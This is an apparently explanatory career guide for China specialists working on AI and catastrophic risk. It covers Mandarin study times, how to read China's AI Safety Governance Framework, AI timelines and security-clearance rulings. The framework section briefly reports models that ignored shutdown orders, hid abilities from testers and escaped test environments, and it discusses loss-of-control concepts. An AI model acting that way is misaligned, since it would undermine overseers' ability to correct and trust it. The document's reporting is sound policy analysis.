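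Safety work may speed up AI development. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots far more useful and profitable. Someone who does similar work at a Chinese company could strengthen a competitor. 80,000 Hours thinks the choice to work there depends on whether the company's leaders already care about the risks, because a junior researcher will struggle to change their minds. It also suggests asking whether the same thing would happen without you. Testing models for dangerous abilities seems safer in this respect than making them more obedient, since the results are less useful for building a better product. A diplomatic success can also backfire if a compromise on AI makes it easier for a government to use the technology for surveillance.

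The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours also warned against promoting effective altruism to the Chinese public. Early publicity at home had left many people thinking, even years later, that the charity mainly advised graduates to earn money and give it away. A bad first impression could do more harm in China, because the government distrusts outside groups that try to start grassroots movements, and an organisation that lands on a blacklist may never get off it. The existing material was also unsuitable, because much of it urged people to donate to charities in Africa, and foreign non-profits couldn't legally raise funds in China. Todd and Tse suggested that anyone who did write for Chinese readers might quote Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BCE who taught universal concern, before Peter Singer.

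The warning against addressing the Chinese public never covered work with experts, and Concordia AI has since shown that an organisation based in China can discuss catastrophic risks in public when it speaks about AI safety and works with established institutions. This weakens the objection that avoiding the public leaves Chinese citizens out of decisions that affect them. Recruiting for a foreign movement would still be a bad idea.

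### Cooperation or deterrence

People who agree on the facts about China can still disagree about how to use them. Those who favour cooperation point to dangers that neither government wants, such as a laboratory leak or an AI system beyond anyone's control. They add that defensive steps often look aggressive to the other side, as American missile defence does to Chinese strategists. They think specialists should explain each side's fears to the other and look for agreements that both would keep.

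Supporters of deterrence think the main danger is a Chinese government that expects to gain from force or from being first, in which case goodwill without strength might invite war. They want specialists to find out what China's leaders value, which threats those leaders would believe, and which of China's military and AI programmes really work.

Schneider's historical examples suggest that understanding another country better can favor either firmness or compromise. He argues that a better understanding of Hitler would have led Britain, France and the United States to stand firm sooner, when Germany was weaker. He also argues that a better understanding of Ho Chi Minh's nationalism would have made the United States more conciliatory in Vietnam. Deciding in advance which of the two China expertise must lead to would remove much of the reason for acquiring it.

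The right balance between deterrence and cooperation also depends on the risk. Someone would have to decide to start a war over Taiwan, so threats can help prevent one. They work better with reassurance, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Nobody can deter an accident with a pathogen, so the case for cooperation is much stronger there. AI involves both problems. Each government might try to deter the other from using AI to attack, but if both respond by rushing to build systems they can't control, deterrence will make an accident more likely.

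## The skills required and the time they take to learn

Whether specialists want to deter China's government or cooperate with it, they first have to work out what its officials have written and how seriously to take it. This draws on five skills, which people learn at very different speeds:

- spoken and written Chinese
- knowledge of the party-state
- a second field, such as machine learning or biosecurity
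- contacts in China and among foreign experts on it
- judgement about sources

The standard for language is high. The 80,000 Hours guide to the skill gives the example of writing a newspaper article about biotechnology in Chinese, but also advises that learning to write Chinese "isn't clearly worth it". The need to write Chinese depends on the job. An analyst has to read regulations and speeches all the time but can write reports in English. Someone running a joint project with a Chinese laboratory may also have to write letters and agreements in formal Chinese, which is very different from the spoken language.

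A reader who understands the party-state can tell which body backs a document and whether anyone has to obey it. With knowledge of a second field, they can also judge whether the document's technical content makes sense. Contacts can explain why a sentence changed between drafts. Readers also need to know which accounts to believe, which is partly a matter of simple habits. In ChinaTalk, Schneider advises readers to be wary of books about China that cite no Chinese sources or that have a dragon or panda metaphor in the title.

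### Reading the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, shows how these skills work together. People abroad often cite it as evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) names two issuers of the document: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Both come under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, which guided the project. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission headed by Xi Jinping, so its backing carries political weight. Experts from universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed too.

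Readers who attribute all this to "the government" lose useful information. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework's third version, which TC260 released in September 2026, to "the government". A foreign laboratory that wants to compare safety tests needs to know which committee to approach.

Small words matter as well. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third version, names two bodies that helped TC260 to draft it. The list doesn't include the emergency response centre, but it ends with *deng*, meaning "and others", so the centre may well have taken part again. A reader who missed that word could assume the centre had dropped out.

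China's AI Safety Governance Framework isn't binding. The announcement from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document. Other sources are less clear about this. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* files it under "cybersecurity regulation", and CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* calls it "an updated set of rules". The CADE page begins with "ChatGPT said:", so somebody probably pasted in a chatbot's summary without reading it through.

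The framework can change what companies do without having legal force. Sheehan and Singer compare it to an American standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described the third version as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, even though it isn't mandatory.

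Some Chinese terms are hard to translate. The word *anquan* in the title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) means both "safety" and "security". TC260's English title uses "safety", while CADE chose "security". Neither conveys how much the word covers. The risks listed in the framework include threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that cut off China's supply of chips. An American researcher who hears that Beijing takes AI safety seriously is unlikely to realise that the dangers include American chip controls.

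*Shikong*, or "loss of control", causes more trouble. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military law scholar Li Qiang writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Version 2.0 uses it for AI that escapes human control, but also for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that escapes official control and reaches terrorists. Counting every use of the term would therefore overstate concern about rogue AI.

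Li proposes that control is lost when an AI system doesn't pursue the goals people intended or when people can't effectively supervise it and step in. He also borrows two tests that international law uses to decide when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising and coordinating the group's operations, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. Two governments could sign the same promise of human control over AI with different tests in mind.

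The English passages printed in the glossary also differ from the Chinese. In Chinese, the drafters wrote that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence "cannot be ruled out", and they put "self-awareness" in quotation marks in the heading. In the English version, the leap "may" happen and the quotation marks are missing, which makes the drafters sound slightly more convinced. Another English passage describes what terrorists might do "without insufficient management" of weapons knowledge, but the Chinese means "without effective management".

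**What changed from version 1.0.** The third version is included in the table because it has replaced the second.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Flaws in the technology; risks in its use | Adds "derivative" risks to society and the environment | Keeps the three classes |
| AI escaping human control | Last item under ethical risks | Preventing it becomes a guiding principle | Keeps the principle; also lists misbehaviour by existing models |
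| Grading of risks | None | Five levels, from low to extremely serious | Keeps grading, in an appendix |
| Safety guidelines | Arranged by type of developer or user | Arranged by stage of an AI system's life | Arranged by stage |
| AI agents | No separate category | No separate category | Own category and a long appendix |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project, lists job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education among the derivative risks. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 also has this class of risks, but TC260's official English text of that version does not include it.

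Sheehan and Singer single out the treatment of open models, whose weights anyone can download, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. One such risk is that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones. The drafters' only remedy is better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. They go further on human control, proposing "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

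Some of the risks that look new in version 2.0 were already in version 1.0, from September 2024. Version 1.0 warned that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to "seize control from humans", and that it could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also told developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks into policy, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI. Version 2.0, from 2025, gave these two dangers more space and a more prominent place.

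China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". His commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, where readers would expect praise.

China neither discovered the danger of rogue AI in 2025 nor passed rules against it that year, though someone who skimmed the framework's English text could conclude that it did both. Sheehan and Singer think it is also mostly wrong to dismiss the framework as propaganda for foreigners because it came with an official translation. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards.

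It is harder to say how much the issue matters to China's leaders. The framework covers nearly 30 risks without ranking them, and Sheehan and Singer note that most of China's binding AI rules came mainly from efforts to control political content. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, one speaker thought the Chinese government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but said "they haven't made up their mind".

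The last mistake would be to use version 2.0 (2025) of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in a briefing today, because it would understate how directly TC260 now addresses uncontrollable AI. Version 3.0 (2026) describes models that ignored orders to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It lists such behaviour among the flaws of models themselves, whereas the 2024 version treated uncontrollable AI as a problem for the future. It also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself, and for research into shared international guidelines on catastrophic risks.

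### How long it takes to learn Chinese

The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allots about 2,200 class hours for students to reach professional proficiency in Mandarin. That takes 88 weeks at 25 class hours a week, or a little over four years at 10 hours a week.

80,000 Hours gives shorter times for a more modest goal. It says an effective learner can hold conversations after 6–18 months of full-time study, but that the written Chinese used in business takes at least several years. The table shows when someone who starts in early January 2027 and takes no holidays would finish under these estimates. The dates for written Chinese are based on reading "several years" as three to five.

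| Goal | Pace | Time needed | Finishing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Full-time | 6–18 months | July 2027 to July 2028 |
| Professional proficiency | 25 class hours a week | 88 weeks | September 2028 |
| Professional proficiency | 15 class hours a week | 147 weeks | October 2029 |
| Professional proficiency | 10 class hours a week | 220 weeks | March 2031 |
| Formal written Chinese | Hard study over several years | 3–5 years | Early 2030 to early 2032 |

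With four weeks of holiday a year, the 88-week course would end in November 2028 and the 220-week course in August 2031. Diplomats also earn a salary while they study, and they do homework on top of their classes. A part-time student with a demanding job may well need more class hours, because they forget more between lessons.

Much of the practice that makes people fluent happens outside class. Talbert (2026) describes the summer course at Middlebury College in Vermont, where students have 15 hours of classes a week for eight weeks and promise not to speak English. That is 120 class hours, about 5% of the institute's total, but the students also speak Chinese while eating, arguing and doing laundry. One student, Chika Dunga, raised $10,400 from supporters to pay for her first summer.

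Benjamin Todd, who studied in Beijing and Dalian, thinks he learned Chinese two to three times faster than is typical with ordinary classroom teaching, so his estimate can't be used to reduce the institute's 2,200 hours. In the 80,000 Hours guide, he recommends living in China, speaking only Chinese, practising one-to-one with a tutor and using flashcard software that repeats words just before the learner would forget them. According to the guide, a university language course costs $300–500 a month and living in Beijing or Shanghai costs about $1,200 a month. Eighteen months would therefore cost about $27,000–30,600, and perhaps half that in a cheaper city such as Xi'an.

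Schneider advises people who aren't native speakers to do as much of this as they can early on, because they will have less time later. He says everyone in the field, including those who speak no Chinese, will claim that their own level is the minimum for writing credibly about China. He also warns that advanced Chinese is "not a golden ticket" to a job. Theodore Waldron, a Middlebury student, told Talbert that it is a "golden ticket", because so few Americans know the language well. Schneider's warning is safer to rely on because junior posts are scarce.

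### How long the other skills take

Nobody has set a number of class hours for understanding the party-state. 80,000 Hours suggests some signs of progress after one to two years:

- the beginnings of a strong network in the country
- something impressive learned, such as near-fluency in the language
- a fairly stable job that teaches the person more about the country
- knowledge of a global problem to combine with it

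Someone who started in January 2027 would reach that point in 2028 or early 2029, and in January 2030 would complete the three years of study or residence that Todd and Tse counted as good knowledge.

These times overlap, so a student can follow TC260's work while taking language classes. The order can also vary. Most of the reading described above requires knowing the institutions and routinely checking originals, and a beginner can start to learn both in English. A biologist who already has a second field could learn a good deal about Chinese biosecurity policy before they can speak much Chinese. People who grew up in China can spend the language-learning years on the other skills.

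Building contacts is the hardest part to speed up. A person can read more documents by working longer hours, but they can't earn a Chinese scientist's trust faster in the same way. Living in China helps more with building contacts than with reading, although it can make a security clearance harder to get.

### What AI leaves for people to do

AI models can now translate a long Chinese policy document in minutes and answer questions about it. AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports on them, can also compare several versions of a text. Whether years of study are still worthwhile depends on which part of the work a person wants to do.

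**Translation** has lost the most value. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard on the safety of generative AI from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, went online in Chinese on 30 June 2025. CSET's English version, by a professional translator and an editor, is dated 28 May 2026, which is 332 days later and almost seven months after the standard took effect. Machine translation could have produced an English version in an afternoon. In 2022 Schneider told beginners that they could win an audience by summarising or translating Chinese sources with a few notes, but the notes are now worth far more than the translation.

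A professional translator is still important where one word could change an agreement, as with "control" or *anquan*. But human translators make mistakes too, and a current model asked to compare the two versions would probably detect that "without insufficient management" reverses the meaning. Someone who can read the original can also check the model's work, which matters most when the stakes are high and nobody else present can do it.

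**Interpretation** is less secure than specialists might hope. People made the mistakes about the framework's legal force, its authors and its first version because they didn't check the originals or didn't know the institutions, even though TC260 had supplied official English translations. An AI agent with all three versions could list the changes and find Geopolitechs' error within minutes. It could also explain that the "T" in GB/T 45654, the generative AI standard, means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. CADE's page shows what can happen when nobody checks a chatbot's work, but an agent that cites its sources makes checking easier.

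People keep an advantage on questions that documents don't answer. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a guide by the think tank CSET to its translations, says it is unclear how far companies rushing to develop new models will follow the standards. To find out, someone has to ask people at those companies and judge whether they are being frank. Finding out how the CAC ranks its nearly 30 risks takes the same kind of work.

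Limited access to information constrains both people and AI. The authorities issued the generative AI standard on 25 April 2025, but it appeared online only 66 days later, and no translator could have shortened that wait. CSET reports that China's standards body now often delays publication. An AI agent can read only what somebody has posted or given it, whereas a person with contacts may hear about a draft while foreign experts can still comment on it, or learn that officials have quietly dropped it.

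Trust is the part of the work that depends most on people. A minister deciding whether a Chinese offer is sincere will want advice from someone who can be questioned and has a reputation to lose. A Chinese scientist will say more over dinner to someone they have known for five years than to a stranger using a translation app. Participants in an unofficial dialogue may not want their words to pass through a foreign company's servers.

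80,000 Hours still thinks spoken Chinese is probably worth learning, even though translation apps are improving rapidly. Many people in China speak little or no English, and those who learned it at school often read it better than they speak it. Speaking Chinese makes friendships easier and shows that the learner takes the country seriously. AI weakens this case for speaking Chinese less than it weakens the case for learning to read it quickly. However, speaking matters in fewer jobs, because only some specialists spend their days with Chinese counterparts.

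For most beginners, AI changes what to learn first. They can use it to read official documents from the first week, and devote their time to practising conversation, studying institutions and making contacts. Learning to write formal Chinese was already of doubtful value for many people, and is harder to justify now that a model can draft a letter for a Chinese colleague to correct.

### Training times and AI timelines

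The finishing dates look late compared with recent AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

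If that happens, even a full-time student who starts in January 2027 will still be studying. The most important early decisions would come before they were ready, and AI would then do much of the work they had trained for.

Other forecasters expect it later, some only slightly. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). A much later forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey predates three years of rapid progress, so it is a weak guide to what researchers think now but useful as a slow scenario.

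The table shows how long each student could use their Chinese before AI overtakes human specialists, assuming the skill has no value before the course ends or after AI is better.

| AI overtakes specialists at the start of | Years of use for a full-time student (finishing September 2028) | Years of use for a part-time student (finishing March 2031) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 0 |
| 2033 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
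| 2047 | 18.3 | 15.8 |

Studying faster makes the biggest proportional difference in the middle case, where AI overtakes China specialists sometime between 2028 and 2047. If it happens in 2028, full-time and part-time students are both too late, and if it happens in 2047, both have plenty of time. Someone who gives equal odds to 2028 and 2047 can expect about nine useful years from full-time study and eight from part-time study. Leaving a good job to study full-time would therefore gain them only about 15 months on average, which they would have to weigh against what they lose by leaving.

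Averages like these can make the investment look better than it is for someone who cares mainly about AI, because all the useful years come from the case in which AI develops slowly. If AI is most dangerous when it develops quickly, the specialist will be unprepared when they are most needed. A person with that view should prefer work they can do in 2027.

### When a long investment still pays

The obvious case is slower progress, which could have political as well as technical causes. The AI Futures Project's forecast explicitly leaves out a substantial deliberate slowdown. A lasting slowdown would probably require an understanding between the United States and China, and people to negotiate it and check that both sides kept to it. Students would then have more time to finish and more work when they did. This is one of the better reasons for someone worried about AI to learn Chinese, although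 it depends on an agreement that others would have to reach first.

Risks other than AI follow different timetables. The dispute over Taiwan has lasted since 1949 and could easily continue for longer than a four-year language course. Talks on nuclear weapons and laboratory safety also depend on people who have known each other for a long time. An AI that outperformed every expert would transform the study of pathogens and missile defence too, but governments would probably still want people they trust to negotiate in person, at least for a while.

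The surest way to start sooner is to choose work that doesn't require fluency in Chinese. A machine-learning engineer can test Chinese models now and ask a colleague or an AI model about the documentation. Schneider points to Justin Sherman, who was publishing articles in major outlets as a third-year undergraduate because he understood technology better than most think-tank researchers who wrote about it. Someone with similar technical knowledge can do useful work while gradually learning Chinese.

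TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024. If it keeps to that schedule, a part-time student who starts in January 2027 will see four more versions before they finish their course. They can read each one in English on the day it comes out, check the key terms against the Chinese with an AI model's help, and ask someone in Beijing about any changes the text doesn't explain. By 2031 they would have four years of practice in both the subject and the language, while a student who waited until their Chinese was good enough would only be starting to learn the subject.

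## How ties to China affect clearances, travel and later jobs

A China specialist can benefit from having a friend in Beijing who can explain why a regulation changed, but would have to declare that friend as a foreign contact when applying for a US security clearance. Only US citizens can get a clearance. Someone who never wants a government job may never need one, since 80,000 Hours expects that few roles at the American think tanks it recommends require it. For everyone else, it is worth reading the rules before travelling to China.

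### How US officials judge foreign ties

Since June 2017, officials across the executive branch have followed the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They must weigh everything they know about a clearance applicant, good and bad, which the guidelines call the "whole-person concept". According to RAND, this means no single issue automatically disqualifies anyone. But one serious problem can still justify a refusal, and officials must resolve any doubt against the applicant. They can also approve someone with a warning.

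Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers the risk that someone could pressure or tempt an applicant through people or property abroad. Officials have to consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets, so a friend in Beijing raises more concern than one in Madrid. Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers people who act as if they favour another country over the United States.

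| Tie | What can count against an applicant | What can count in their favour |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and colleagues | Contact that creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation | Contact that is both casual and infrequent |
| Family | Close relatives abroad, or a shared home with someone whose ties create a risk | Deep, long-standing ties to the United States |
| Money and property | Substantial interests that someone could use as leverage | Interests too small or routine to matter |
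| Foreign government work | Taking or seeking any job in a foreign government or military | Authorisation under US law |
| Foreign citizenship | Acquiring one, or hiding a foreign passport | Citizenship that comes only from birth or parents, with no sign of preference |

Neither guideline lists living abroad as a problem in itself, but Guideline B mentions conduct abroad that leaves someone open to blackmail. A guideline on personal conduct covers acts that are illegal in either the foreign country or the United States, and it treats deliberately leaving facts off the form as a serious matter. An applicant can therefore lose a clearance for hiding a friendship that would not have disqualified them.

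### Recent decisions on China and Taiwan

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its decisions on disputed clearances for defence contractors' staff, with the names removed. Officials who object to an applicant send them a list of reasons. The applicant can answer and have an administrative judge decide. Either side can then appeal.

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026) concerns an American whose wife grew up in China and became a US citizen in 2022. Her retired parents, two aunts, two cousins and a friend still lived in China. A judge granted the clearance in December 2025, partly because the wife had "minimal contact" with her family, but the appeal board reversed the decision in February 2026.

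The applicant's wife had called her parents every week or two until the clearance process began, then cut back to about once a month to protect his job. The board gave this little credit because the relationship itself hadn't changed. It also held that an applicant with relatives in a hostile country has a "very heavy burden" to overcome, even when those relatives have no connection with the government. The couple's $400,000 in American assets and their child's life in the United States were not enough, though the board said the man's character was not in question. Dropping Chinese friends just before applying is therefore unlikely to help, and a specialist who does so loses the contacts they went to China to make.

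Nine days earlier, in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026), the board had reversed another clearance grant, this one to a contractor's employee in his mid-twenties. He was born in the United States, grew up in Taiwan and came back for college in 2018. He called his mother in Taiwan every week and his father every month, had about $300 in a Taiwanese bank, and had done several months of compulsory military service there. The board found that he hadn't shown deep and long-standing ties to the United States. Few people of that age own a home or have had a long career, so recent graduates may find this condition harder to meet than older applicants do.

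Richard Cefola was the judge the board overruled in that case. Three months later, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00460*, Cefola (2026) refused a clearance to a consultant born in Taiwan whose father had retired from its air force as a lieutenant colonel. The consultant had 55 other contacts with Taiwanese citizenship, 30 of whom still lived on the island. Cefola applied the heavy burden used for ties to China because Beijing puts pressure on Taiwan. He thought some of the 55 contacts might have been acceptable, but the consultant had described them all as casual and infrequent and sent no evidence about any of them.

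People who study in Taipei instead of Beijing still need to account for the friends they make there. Anyone who may want a clearance later should keep a list of the people they stay in touch with, noting how they met, what each person does and how often they talk.

Other applicants with ties to China have succeeded. In June 2026, Hale (2026) granted a clearance in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* to a Spanish-born professor at a leading American university. He had co-owned two American technology companies with two Chinese nationals who had been his doctoral students, and had attended scientific conferences in China two or three times, most recently in 2019. He had disclosed the companies on his application, and during the case he resigned from two advisory boards linked to the Spanish government.

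Two older decisions also favoured the applicant. In *ISCR Case No. 08-06473*, Goldstein (2011) granted a clearance to a man with business contacts, a long-time friend and a small bank account in China, because his ties to the United States were much stronger. Goldstein was also one of the three board members who ruled against the young man from Taiwan, so a lenient judge can't fully explain the outcome. In a case brought by the Department of Defense (2014), a naturalised citizen with family in China won after working on classified projects for 15 years.

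In all six decisions, the judges based their rulings on relatives, friends, or business or official ties, not on a period of study. The decisions are good evidence of how judges weigh such ties, but they apply only indirectly to a student who makes a few friends during a year in Beijing.

Disputed cases can also take years. The professor applied in July 2023, received the objections two years later and won in June 2026. The consultant applied in September 2022 and lost in May 2026. Unlike a tenured professor, a graduate who needs an income often can't wait that long.

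### What the statistics show

Bloomberg News' *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* analysed more than 26,000 clearance decisions on federal contractors since 1996. From 2000 to 2009, the Pentagon denied 44% of applicants with family, financial or other links to China, the same rate as for applicants with links to other countries. From 2010 to October 2019, the denial rate for applicants with links to China rose to 61%.

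The 61% figure is too high to indicate a student's own chance of refusal, because judges mostly write decisions when officials have already objected and never see the easy cases. Jones reports in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on a recruitment site's blog, that the Pentagon's main clearance office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded only 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22%. That rate is too low to be a guide, because the total includes routine checks that have nothing to do with secrets. Denial rates also differ between agencies. In the last figures that named them, from six years earlier, the CIA denied 8.5% and the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.0%.

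Bloomberg's and Jones's percentages don't show how many people with Chinese contacts applied, or how many gave up while they waited. Some applicants with links to China may also have lost for other reasons, since the 13 guidelines cover debts, drugs and dishonesty too, which applicants can control more than where their relatives live.

Any exact probability of getting a clearance, or exact waiting time, quoted for people who have lived in China is a guess, and better figures may not arrive soon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed official clearance data from fiscal 2024 and found that more than 60% of it was inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). The office that oversees clearances also lacks reliable data on how long they take.

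### Whether time in China counts against an applicant

With no usable statistics, people rely on practitioners' opinions. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that spending significant time in China, or having close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. Her point about contacts matches the guidelines and the decisions. The effect of time in China is her own judgement, though a long stay usually produces more contacts.

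Schneider wrote in ChinaTalk in 2022 that time in China, especially recent time, is a barrier to getting a clearance because investigators had found it very hard to verify anything there since the pandemic. He thought the odds were probably slightly better for someone who had been on a recognised programme than for someone who had freelanced. He had no data, but his reasoning fits the rule that officials resolve doubts against the applicant. A university can confirm when a student enrolled, where they lived and who taught them, but there may be nobody who can confirm what a freelance translator did.

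80,000 Hours says it has heard that a background in China, "possibly even just visiting", could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. It doesn't name the jobs or its sources, so the claim is a reason to ask an employer rather than cancel a trip.

USCET wants agencies to give students clearer guidance on clearances, but it concedes that the government can't say exactly what kind of study would be best for security purposes.

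Years in China need not end a government career, as the often-cited case of Matthew Pottinger shows. He reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* from 1998 to 2005 and became US deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he left China when its relations with the United States were better, 14 years before taking that post, and he had worked for American and British news organisations. 80,000 Hours expects people with that background to face less trouble than people who worked for bodies linked to the Chinese government.

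The Boren Awards, which pay for Americans who want federal careers to study foreign languages, are also a less reassuring sign than they were. USCET found that they are among the programmes that no longer send people to mainland China, though 80,000 Hours still cites them as listing China among their preferred destinations.

The Boren Awards are evidence that the US government still wants Mandarin speakers, but they no longer show that it is comfortable with people learning the language in Beijing. Mandarin was the most popular language among the 2024 scholarship recipients, with 51 students compared with 34 for Russian, according to the program. Two of the four 2026–27 winners named in BYU's *Students Receive Boren Awards to Study Languages Abroad* will also study it.

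### Clearances in the UK

British officials look more directly at where applicants have lived. Applicants for Security Check clearance, which many civil service posts require, normally need to have lived in the UK for the past five years. Developed Vetting, which covers the most sensitive work, normally requires ten years. Departments can make exceptions, including for some people who were studying abroad, but some departments are more willing to do so than others.

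A British graduate who spends two years in Shanghai and returns in 2029 might therefore not have five unbroken years of residence until 2034. Two years in Canada would create the same gap, although Chinese contacts would probably prompt more questions. The graduate should ask the department they want to join how it treats study abroad, because a careers adviser's general answer may not apply there. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether any British think-tank jobs require a clearance.

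### Travel, detention and sanctions

Chinese authorities can use an exit ban to stop someone from leaving the country during a criminal investigation or even a business dispute. A traveller may learn of the ban only at the airport. In July 2025 an exit ban kept a Wells Fargo banker in China, and the bank suspended staff travel there. China also doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a traveller whom officials regard as a Chinese citizen may get little help from another country's embassy.

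The danger to students is real but small. Academics and officials told USCET that incidents involving American students and scholars are extremely rare. The type of work matters more than the length of stay. Someone in a language class attracts less suspicion than someone who interviews officials or gathers data on companies for a foreign consultancy, a type of firm that China has been cracking down on. Foreigners who handle sensitive government information, such as a leaked draft regulation accepted from a friendly contact, also risk prosecution under the State Secrets Law.

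Travel advice changes quickly, so travellers should check it before they book and again before they leave. In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its warning for mainland China to level 2 of 4, "exercise increased caution". 80,000 Hours advises people not to go if their own government recommends against it, and ignoring the government's advice can also invalidate travel insurance.

Intelligence officers have also approached American students in China and, in a few documented cases, recruited them, according to USCET. Schneider warns people about unexpected LinkedIn messages, supposed think-tank employees who pay for research, and anyone offering money in China. A typical request might be for a short, well-paid paper based on public sources. Contact with a foreign intelligence service is one of the concerns under Guideline B, so a student who receives such an offer should turn it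 down, keep the messages and tell their university.

People can also lose access to China because of their employer. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on European and British politicians, academics and institutions, in response to Western sanctions on Chinese officials. The sanctions barred their targets from travelling to China or doing business with it. One target was MERICS, the Berlin institute that co-wrote the semiconductor report with SNV. In April 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, but not those on MERICS. A candidate for a job there should ask whether current and former staff can now get visas.

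### Chinese employers under US restrictions

The US government restricts trade with several organisations where an AI safety researcher might want to work. They include Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is unusually active in promoting international cooperation on safety. The Commerce Department claims that the academy sought advanced technology for military purposes.

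These restrictions apply mainly to exports and don't generally forbid anyone from taking a job. But giving a colleague controlled technical information can count as an export, so an American engineer needs legal advice before starting. 80,000 Hours also thinks that time at such an organisation could make it harder to get a US clearance or join sensitive projects with American partners later, depending on the person's circumstances.

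The rule on government employers is firmer, since officials can treat any job in a foreign government or military as a sign of foreign preference. It is less clear whether they would apply this to a Chinese state university or a think tank under a ministry. Someone who wants to work in Washington later would do better to work at a Western university and run a joint project with such an institution than to join its staff.

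### Limits on Chinese students and researchers

Chinese citizens face restrictions in both directions. A US presidential proclamation from May 2020 bars graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that US officials link to military technology. The proclamation can affect someone because of where they took their first degree, whatever they plan to study. President Trump said in September 2025 that he hoped for more Chinese students in the United States, but USCET notes that visa scrutiny had increased.

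In the UK, students from China and certain other countries have needed security vetting since September 2020 before postgraduate study in AI and other subjects with possible military uses. Applicants benefit from finding out early how long vetting takes, because a university offer won't help them if approval arrives after the course starts.

Studying abroad for more than six months may also disqualify Chinese students from certain public-sector jobs in China, such as police posts in the public security and judicial systems. These aren't obvious jobs for someone working on catastrophic risks, but a student who hopes to enter a ministry should check its recruitment notices before going abroad.

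US citizens face scrutiny too. In a report published by KTVZ, an American television station, Asian American diplomats describe very long waits for clearances, a flawed appeals process and limits, sometimes based on incorrect information, on where they may serve. Members of both parties have drafted legislation to address some of these complaints because they fear losing people who know Asian languages and cultures.

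The guidelines prohibit officials from discriminating by race or national origin, but officials must consider where an applicant's relatives live, and Americans whose parents came from China are far more likely than other Americans to have relatives there. Bloomberg's figures can't show how much of the rise in denials came from prejudice, because the reporters classified applicants by their connections to China, not by their ancestry.

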